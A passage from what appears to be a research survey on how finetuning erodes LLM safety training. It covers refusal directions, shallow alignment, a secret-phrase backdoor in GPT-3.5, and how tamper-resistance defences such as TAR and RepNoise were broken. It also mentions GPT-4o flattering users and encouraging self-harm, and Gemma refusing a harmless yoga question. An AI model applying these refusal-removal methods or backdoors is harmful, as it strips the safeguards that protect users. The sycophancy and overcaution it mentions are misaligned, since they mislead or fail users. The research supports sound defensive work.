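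Safe LoRA applies the same idea to adapters. It projects the adapters of selected layers onto a safety-aligned subspace, a set of directions associated with the model's safety training. This keeps the part of each change that lies along those directions and discards the rest. As Lyu and colleagues note, this needs no further training, so a developer can apply it to an existing adapter. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* credits it with reducing the safety risk while preserving usefulness. The likely weakness is that the discarded part may contain some of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

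SaLoRA, short for safety-alignment preserved low-rank adaptation, builds the protection into LoRA finetuning itself. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) proposes another way to preserve safety during finetuning, and cites both methods along with at least seven others that have the same goal. Researchers are still publishing new methods at that rate, which suggests that none has solved the problem.

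### Retesting

None of these methods is reliable, so a developer has to test the finished model. Toh and Jain point out that a company's evaluation of its release does not apply to models derived from it, and Qi's results show how far a derivative's safety can diverge from the original's after a single pass through a harmless dataset.

The choice of test matters more than its size. A developer who tested Lyu's mathematics model only on AdvBench would have seen 0.26% compliance, passed the model, and missed the 11% compliance on DirectHarm4. The results on disguised mathematics questions suggest that tests should include harmful requests that look like the model's ordinary work, so a test for a medical chatbot would need some that look like questions from patients. Testing with and without the system prompt also makes sense, because other people may run the model without it.

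A model's average safety score can stay the same after finetuning even if the model gets worse on some requests and better on others. Suppose a finetuned model refuses ten harmful requests that it used to answer, and answers ten that it used to refuse. Its rate of harmful compliance is unchanged, although the ten new answers may be much more dangerous than the ten old ones. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the share of safety prompts on which a model gets worse, instead of its average loss over all of them. A developer can apply the same idea to testing by comparing the original and finetuned models request by request.

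Safety tests should be run on the version of a model that people will use. Many developers compress a model after finetuning it, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* mentions experiments from 2024 in which storing weights in 2 bits left models more vulnerable than storing them in 4 or 8. Testing the uncompressed model would not reveal this. If an intermediary compresses the model, as often happens on Hugging Face, the developer may never see the version that most people download.

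Retesting a modified model is much better at catching accidental damage to its safety training than sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a secret phrase. It complied with 63.3% of their test requests when the phrase was included but only 4.2% when it wasn't, which was fewer than the ordinary model did under some system prompts. Someone who builds on a stranger's modified model can't rule out this kind of sabotage by testing harmful requests, no matter how many they try.

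Henderson and colleagues, who also ran the 2023 experiments, wanted companies to warn customers that safeguards may not survive finetuning and to share the tools for restoring them. They found that most companies at the time kept their safety methods private even when they released the model.

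## Why safety training is easily undone: studies from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have studied the models themselves to learn why finetuning on harmless data, even a hundred arithmetic questions, can weaken refusals. Testing can show that this happens but not why. Researchers have examined which words of an answer safety tuning affects, which weights and internal signals produce a refusal, and whether tuning removes unwanted abilities or only hides them. Most of this work uses open-weight models because it requires the weights and often the base model for comparison.

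### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety-tuned models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using the same 330 harmful requests as the 2023 finetuning experiments. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

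To test how much these openings matter, the researchers used base models, which have no safety tuning. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. Tuning could therefore make a model look safe by making a few opening words more likely and changing almost nothing else.

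Qi and colleagues checked whether this happens by comparing tuned and base models one token at a time. They took a harmful answer to each request and calculated, at each position $t$,

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the RLHF objective, applied to a single prediction. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

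In a toy example, a model's answer to a harmful request can open with "Sure" or "Sorry". After "Sure", the model either gives the harmful answer or stops and refuses.

| | Base model | Shallow tuning | Deep tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening with "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of carrying on harmfully after "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a harmful answer | 0.72 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
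| The same, once "Sure" is back at 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Shallow and deep tuning both produce a divergence from the base model of 1.54 at the opening word. At the next step, the divergence is 0.002 under shallow tuning and 1.99 under deep tuning. Both tuned models would pass ordinary safety tests, since each gives a harmful answer less than 1% of the time. But if later finetuning restores the base model's opening word, the shallow model becomes almost as harmful as the base model, while the deep one still abandons the harmful answer 95% of the time.

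Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the answers used in training. In instruction finetuning, a model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally writes the first step of a bomb recipe and then refuses to continue. RLHF scores answers that the model itself produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises the text that would follow one.

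Real models behave much like the toy one. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful completion 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when the first 40 were. When the researchers finetuned the same model on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, so those predictions changed most. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The account also fits the extra damage that He and colleagues found from answers rewritten as lists.

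### Training the refusal deeper

If safety training is shallow because of the examples it uses, different examples should make it less shallow. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal, sometimes mid-sentence. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these and, to keep it useful, on its own answers to ordinary requests.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
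|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answer already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The top two rows closely resemble the training examples, so the lower two are better evidence that the retraining had a general effect. The retrained model also lost less of its safety than the original did when the researchers finetuned it on harmless data. Finetuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

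A second remedy changes the finetuning itself. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right)$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the training token more likely than it originally was. The setting $\beta_t$ controls how fast. Qi and colleagues made it large for the first five tokens and small, at 0.1, for the rest. If finetuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, the weight is 0.02 where $\beta_t$ is 2, which all but stops further change, and 0.89 where $\beta_t$ is 0.1.

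When Llama-2-7B-Chat was finetuned to summarise dialogues, harmful compliance was 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the constrained one, while the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. On school mathematics, the constraint lowered accuracy more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, and reduced harmful compliance only from 3.3% to 2.0%. Gemma lost almost no safety in ordinary finetuning, so the constraint could do little to help. The Llama results are the best evidence for the depth account, because protecting five tokens prevented most of the damage. The method suits a company that finetunes models for customers on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

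Later work confirms that how far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe-answer tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested models by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examining the model's internal state there. That state clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A shallowly tuned model's internal state can therefore show that its answer is harmful long after refusal has become unlikely.

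### The weights that refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They found that about 3% of the weights fit this description. They also split each weight matrix into simple components, or ranks, much like those LoRA adds, and found that about 2.5% of these ranks were critical to safety.

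Without the critical weights, the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests, up from none. Wei and colleagues say its usefulness was largely unaffected, but they accepted average accuracy as low as 50% on six standard tests, compared with 58% for the original. Guessing would score roughly 37%, so a drop to 50% could be a substantial loss. The result for ranks is clearer, because in one case compliance reached 71% while accuracy stayed at 58%.

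Even a "sparse" 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, and refusal also depends on weights outside that set. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important to safety without sparing those that ordinary tasks also use, accuracy fell to about 35%. A model needs general ability to understand a request well enough to detect the harm in it and refuse.

An obvious way to protect the critical weights is to freeze them during finetuning, and this worked badly. With nothing frozen, finetuning on 10 Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance to 53%, and 100 examples raised it to 94%. With 67% of the weights frozen, starting with those most important to safety, the figures were 23% and 89%. (Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. He and colleagues, with a stricter judge and different settings, found far lower compliance, so the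 difference made by freezing is more informative than the absolute rates.)

Finetuning apparently creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Refusals may well depend on a small share of the weights, but leaving those weights unchanged is not enough to preserve them. The experiments covered only Llama 2-Chat, because few openly available models at the time had strong safety training. Wei and colleagues warn that other models may differ. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites newer work that also finds safety training depends on only a small fraction of a model's neurons and acts like a yes-or-no classifier.

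### One refusal direction, or several

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further a token's activations lie along a concept's direction, the more strongly the model represents that concept.

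Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single such direction largely controlled refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Suppressing it made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refuse far fewer, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless instructions too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

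The result was striking because the models came from five families whose developers had tuned them in different ways. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, and said that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal, or something people have no word for.

The claim that refusal has only one direction didn't last long. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for cones, which have the form

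$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions and the $\lambda_i$ say how much of each to mix in. In a refusal cone, every such mixture controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

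Perpendicular directions can still be part of one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one sometimes weakened another in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing either left the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. Several directions met this test, and in a small Gemma model their effects on refusal added together. Each further direction had less effect than the last, and the search used the same target answers throughout, so the number of mechanisms is unknown.

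*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why a single direction had seemed to be enough. It compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The kinds share a core of internal features, so one direction can control refusal effectively even though other features shape its style.

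### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Training a model to comply therefore need not make it worse at recognising harmful requests. According to a forum post about the study, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, activations at the last token of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat format's markers, they group by whether the model will refuse.

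To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

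A reader of the post objected that replying "No" isn't refusing, because a model that refused would have declined to answer the question. The refusal direction might therefore only produce words that sound like refusal. The researchers largely agreed, and wrote that the direction seems to elicit such words directly. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. If models don't, that fits the depth account very well.

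Zhao and colleagues found that finetuning a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal impact on its internal representation of harmfulness. They used that representation as a detector, and on one Qwen model it caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's dedicated safety filter, caught 17.8%. They also found that the directions representing harmfulness inside the model vary between subjects, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Training that weakens this shared refusal direction could therefore weaken refusals on many subjects.

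*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model detected harm in its middle layers, in much the same way for every language. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came mostly in the late layers, growing in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The activation directions for harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that stayed between -0.10 and 0.10. Strengthening the harm signal at layer 10 had no lasting effect, as the increase faded before the output. A model can therefore detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse in only one.

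The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, about the Allen Institute's OLMo models, warns that such directions can pick up superficial features, such as particular words, and may look accurate until researchers test them on different kinds of text. Still, developers have begun to build on the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) finetunes a model so that the two directions move together, in the hope that the model will refuse whatever it detects as harmful.

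### Abilities that tuning leaves in place

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied finetuning in models small enough to examine in detail. They trained one to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then finetuned it to count the letter b. The strings in the finetuning data always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one, which is roughly what it learned to do. The researchers call the added part a wrapper, and when they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the original ability came back.

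A more realistic test used language models that write short stories for children. These models were finetuned to stop writing plot twists, then trained to write them again. For comparison, a model whose pretraining data contained no twists received the same training.

| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
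| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, the two models produced similar numbers of twists. The model that had once learned them recovered much faster, so finetuning had suppressed the ability without deleting it. The comparison model eventually caught up, so leaving something out of pretraining delays learning it but does not prevent it. The top row shows one of several ways of training the twists away, and some of the others left more twists at the start. Finetuning also changed the models more deeply when it used larger steps, so it doesn't always produce a wrapper.

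Safety tuning seems to work in a similar way. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared instruction finetuning on refusals, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from bad answers. All three changed the weights very little, but the changes moved unsafe requests towards the null space of certain weight matrices while leaving safe requests almost unaffected. A vector $x$ is in the null space of a matrix $W$ if $Wx = 0$, so the layer passes nothing on for that part of its input. These findings come from experiments with an artificial language in which an instruction is safe or unsafe depending on what it is combined with, just as "design" is unsafe with "bomb" but not with "cycle". The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

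If safety training only puts a thin filter in front of intact abilities, that would explain why it changes few weights, takes little training and is easily disrupted. It would also explain why models can lose their refusals and remain as capable as before.

### Elasticity: a pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make the stronger claim that a tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone finetunes it further, as a stretched spring returns to its natural length. They call this elasticity.

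The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to share its capacity between datasets, and it does best overall by favouring the largest. Ji and colleagues prove that when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the damage to its fit on each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

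$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\propto\; |\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the pretraining or safety data and $\Delta$ is how much worse the model fits it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data gets worse about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The same relation holds for two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

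According to Ji and colleagues, the theorem's main limitation is that it depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice developers train on one after another, and the last run uses only the new data. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how much a given finetuning run will reduce safety.

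One experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards an earlier stage of its training than forward to a later one. Across three models and three datasets, the loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large on Alpaca (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama-2-7B) but often tiny on safety data (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case).

In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when the task was to write positive film reviews. The fall was also faster at first in larger Qwen models (the study compared 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of one small model that had gone through more pretraining.

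Larger and better-trained models may instead lose their safety training faster because they tend to learn anything from fewer examples, including how to be unsafe. This could explain the results without any tendency to return to their pretrained behavior. The ranges are also narrow, with the amount of pretraining varying only from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

### How harmless training reaches the refusals

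Training on harmless data weakens refusals more when the examples push the model's weights in a direction that conflicts with safety, but much of the damage occurs without this conflict. The gradient-correcting method A-GEM tries to prevent such conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested its role by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one model, training on these examples raised harmful compliance to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Compliance stayed above 52% however the researchers had done the original safety training.

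*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. A training step can start out perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety and still lead to a place where the next step is not. Suppose the task depends on a number $a$, safety depends on a number $s$, both start at zero, and the loss is

$$L(a,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + a s$$

The gradient with respect to $s$ equals $a$, which starts at zero, so the first step changes only $a$. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ becomes 0.1. The gradient with respect to $s$ is then also 0.1, so the second step moves $s$ to −0.01, and the third moves it to −0.029. The term $as$ makes the path curve, and a developer who checked only the first gradient would not detect the curve.

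The paper proves that safety must degrade when the shape of the loss meets certain conditions. Those conditions can't hold for every dataset, since Lyu and colleagues found no drop in safety after finetuning on medical conversations. But the proof explains why a single check at the start of training is unreliable, and why *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead tracks how far the weights drift in dangerous directions over a whole run.

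### Larger models and longer safety training

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different aspects of the same change. Safety training could leave a model's underlying abilities intact, depend on a small share of the weights, act through a few directions in the activations, and mainly affect how an answer opens. *Beyond Safe Data* and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* both present several of these accounts together. Only the strongest versions are wrong, since refusal is not literally one direction and protecting a fixed set of weights does not preserve it.

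The accounts differ most over whether more safety training helps. According to Ji's experiments, it makes safety fall more steeply during later finetuning. The depth account implies that more of the same training achieves little, because a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. It also implies that different examples can help a good deal, and Qi's 256 recovery examples support this, at least for harmless finetuning. The findings are compatible because Ji and colleagues trained their models on unsafe answers, and recovery examples didn't reliably protect against harmful data either. Developers therefore have good reason to add recovery examples if they are worried about losing safety by accident, but much less reason to expect more refusal training to help against deliberate removal.

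The evidence for larger models is thinner and mixed. Elasticity predicts that they will lose their safety training faster, but Ji and colleagues compared the speed of that loss across model sizes only up to 7 billion parameters. The wrapper account implies that a more capable model has more abilities to expose when its refusals fail. However, Wollschläger's larger models had more directions that control refusal, and Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, treats that kind of geometry as harder to remove. Size did not make refusal robust in Arditi's study, where one direction was enough to disable it even at 72 billion parameters. These accounts give developers no grounds to expect that size alone will make safety training last. If tuning mostly hides abilities learned in pretraining, developers have to make the tuning resist tampering or filter the pretraining data so that the model has fewer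 harmful abilities to hide.

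## Attempts to make safety training survive modification, 2022 to 2026

Most remedies for refusals lost by accident depend on the person doing the finetuning to use them, and someone who wants to remove the refusals won't. Hossain and colleagues, who built TamperBench, sort defences by whether they act before a model's release, during later finetuning or after that finetuning. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on the first kind, because the other two require control over the finetuning.

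*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

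The same survey lists 16 open technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. Casper and colleagues argue that enough finetuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make tampering "sufficiently onerous".

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim of tamper resistance must likewise specify the attacker's tools and effort, and researchers usually measure effort in finetuning steps. The model must also stay useful, because otherwise a developer could meet any such claim by replacing its weights with random numbers.

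### Self-destructing models and representation noising

In 2022, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which would resist learning harmful tasks. During training, they simulated an adversary finetuning the model and changed the weights to keep the adversary's loss as high as possible. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a form of meta-learning, which here means training a model to respond in a particular way to further training. Henderson's team used BERT-style models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words instead of writing answers. Other researchers later extended the idea to small image classifiers and image generators.

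In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced representation noising, or RepNoise. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat so that its internal activations on harmful questions and answers looked like random noise at every layer. They hoped to remove the harmful information so that later finetuning couldn't recover it. In their tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after finetuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They assumed that an attacker would only finetune the model and not edit its weights in other ways, and they acknowledged that sufficiently aggressive finetuning could still break the defence.

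### TAR: training against simulated tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known defence of this kind. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it mainly to dangerous knowledge and only secondarily to refusals. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first gave it an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled its activations on text about a subject such as biological weapons. This safeguard didn't need to be durable. The second phase was meant to make it so, by solving

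$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release, $a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a collection $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after that attack. The tamper-resistance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is computed on the attacked weights and is low when the safeguard still works. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is computed on the weights before the attack and is low when the model remains useful. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between these aims.

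One round of training goes as follows:

1. The developer copies the current model and finetunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner level.
2. The developer measures $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on the finetuned copy and computes which change to its weights would lower that loss.
3. The developer applies this change to the original weights, as if the simulated attack had simply added a fixed amount to them. (The exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, which is too expensive.)
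4. The developer adds a second change, computed on harmless text, that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Steps 2 to 4 are the outer level.
5. The developer throws the copy away and starts again from the updated original.

Each round averages over several simulated attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. Their loss for usefulness has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \big\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

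The first is the usual next-token loss on harmless text $x$. The second penalises the model when its activations $h_\theta(x)$ move away from $h_{\theta_0}(x)$, its activations at the start of this phase.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows how the two levels interact. Suppose $w$ starts at 0, an attacker wants it at 1, and each attack moves it a tenth of the remaining distance, so the first attack reaches 0.1. If the defender's loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, its gradient at 0.1 is 0.9, and a step of size 0.1 moves the original weight to −0.09. The next attack then reaches only 0.019. But if ordinary tasks work best with $w$ at 0, the defender's step has made the model less useful, and the second loss will pull the weight back toward 0.

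Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When they maximised the attacker's loss, as Henderson's team had, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With that loss, the defence eventually held for all 64 simulated steps.

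They tested the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. Guessing scores 25%. They then finetuned each model in up to 26 different ways, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the scores. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method of removing knowledge:

| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU, before tampering | RMU, after | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after |
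|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Finetuning removed almost all of RMU's effect but left most of TAR's intact. However, TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

The version of TAR for refusals was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Most of the excitement about TAR concerned the version that restricts a model's knowledge, which provides little evidence about whether a model will keep refusing.

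### How the early claims fell

RepNoise and TAR were good candidates for an outside test because their developers had published the models and said clearly what would count as failure. Qi and colleagues, a team from Princeton and Google that included Henderson, mostly tested the kinds of finetuning that the developers claimed the models could resist. TAR's developers had originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of finetuning, across 28 test attacks.

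Random variation between runs was enough to defeat both RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise software always presented the finetuning examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues changed only this, turning on random shuffling, and ran each test five times. At two of the settings that RepNoise's developers had used, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama model. They also repeated three of TAR's own tests five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. The published figures were accurate, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

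Other small changes to the finetuning setup did more damage. Both defences failed more reliably when finetuning used standard software instead of their developers' own, or a slightly different training schedule. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's resistance to an instability in the first few steps of finetuning, which could ruin the attacker's model. When they stabilised those steps, TAR's protection largely disappeared.

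The results also depended on how the questions were asked. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions, which suggested that it had no knowledge of the subject. When the researchers put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45% without further finetuning. TAR's developers found that biology text had slipped into the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they released a second version. This version passed the chat-format test, but it often produced gibberish in reply to questions such as "What is microbiology?"

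The tests in the original TAR paper had also missed most of the harm to the model's general ability:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Harmful compliance (330 policy-based requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

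The bottom row shows results for the harmful requests from the 2023 finetuning experiments. Training the model to suppress its knowledge of biological weapons made it more likely to help with fraud or malware, probably because the extra training weakened its refusals, as other finetuning does.

Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging TAR's test results. Of its 28 tests for biosecurity, 20 were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence, as TAR's developers had reported. Averaging all 28 gives those two failures little weight, but an attacker needs only one method that works, and LoRA is among the cheapest and most popular.

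Neither RepNoise nor TAR seems to have removed the information it targeted. After finetuning on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions. The TAR model's biology score recovered after finetuning on text that TAR's developers had chosen because it contained nothing the model was supposed to forget. Unrelated text could not have restored knowledge that was gone. These results suggest that the two methods hid abilities without removing them, as the evidence indicates simpler safety tuning does.

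The revised TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of finetuning, which is about the best that outside tests have found for any defence. According to Hossain and colleagues, the survey by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best result in tests by other groups is several hundred. Casper (2025) gave a lower estimate in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, of "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

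Step counts are a crude measure, because steps vary in size and in how many examples they use, but they can still show a gap this wide. Several hundred steps on a model with 8 billion parameters is a small job for anyone who already finetunes models.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Developers had tested their defences with different attacks and different measures of harm and usefulness, so nobody could compare the results. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were benign finetuning, with and without LoRA. Six were finetuning with harmful intent, and the ninth altered the model's internal activations while it ran, without changing the weights.

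An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and kind of tampering. Among the results that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%, the researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Searching for the worst case avoids the problem with averages in TAR's original tests.

All 21 models failed, including the five that other researchers had specially hardened, and each had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores for the six malicious kinds of finetuning ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84. LoRA averaged 0.81 and full finetuning 0.82, so an attacker loses almost no effectiveness by using LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources.

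Benign finetuning also raised harm scores, with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious finetuning. The search picked the most harmful of 40 settings, so a typical developer would likely get a score below 0.35.

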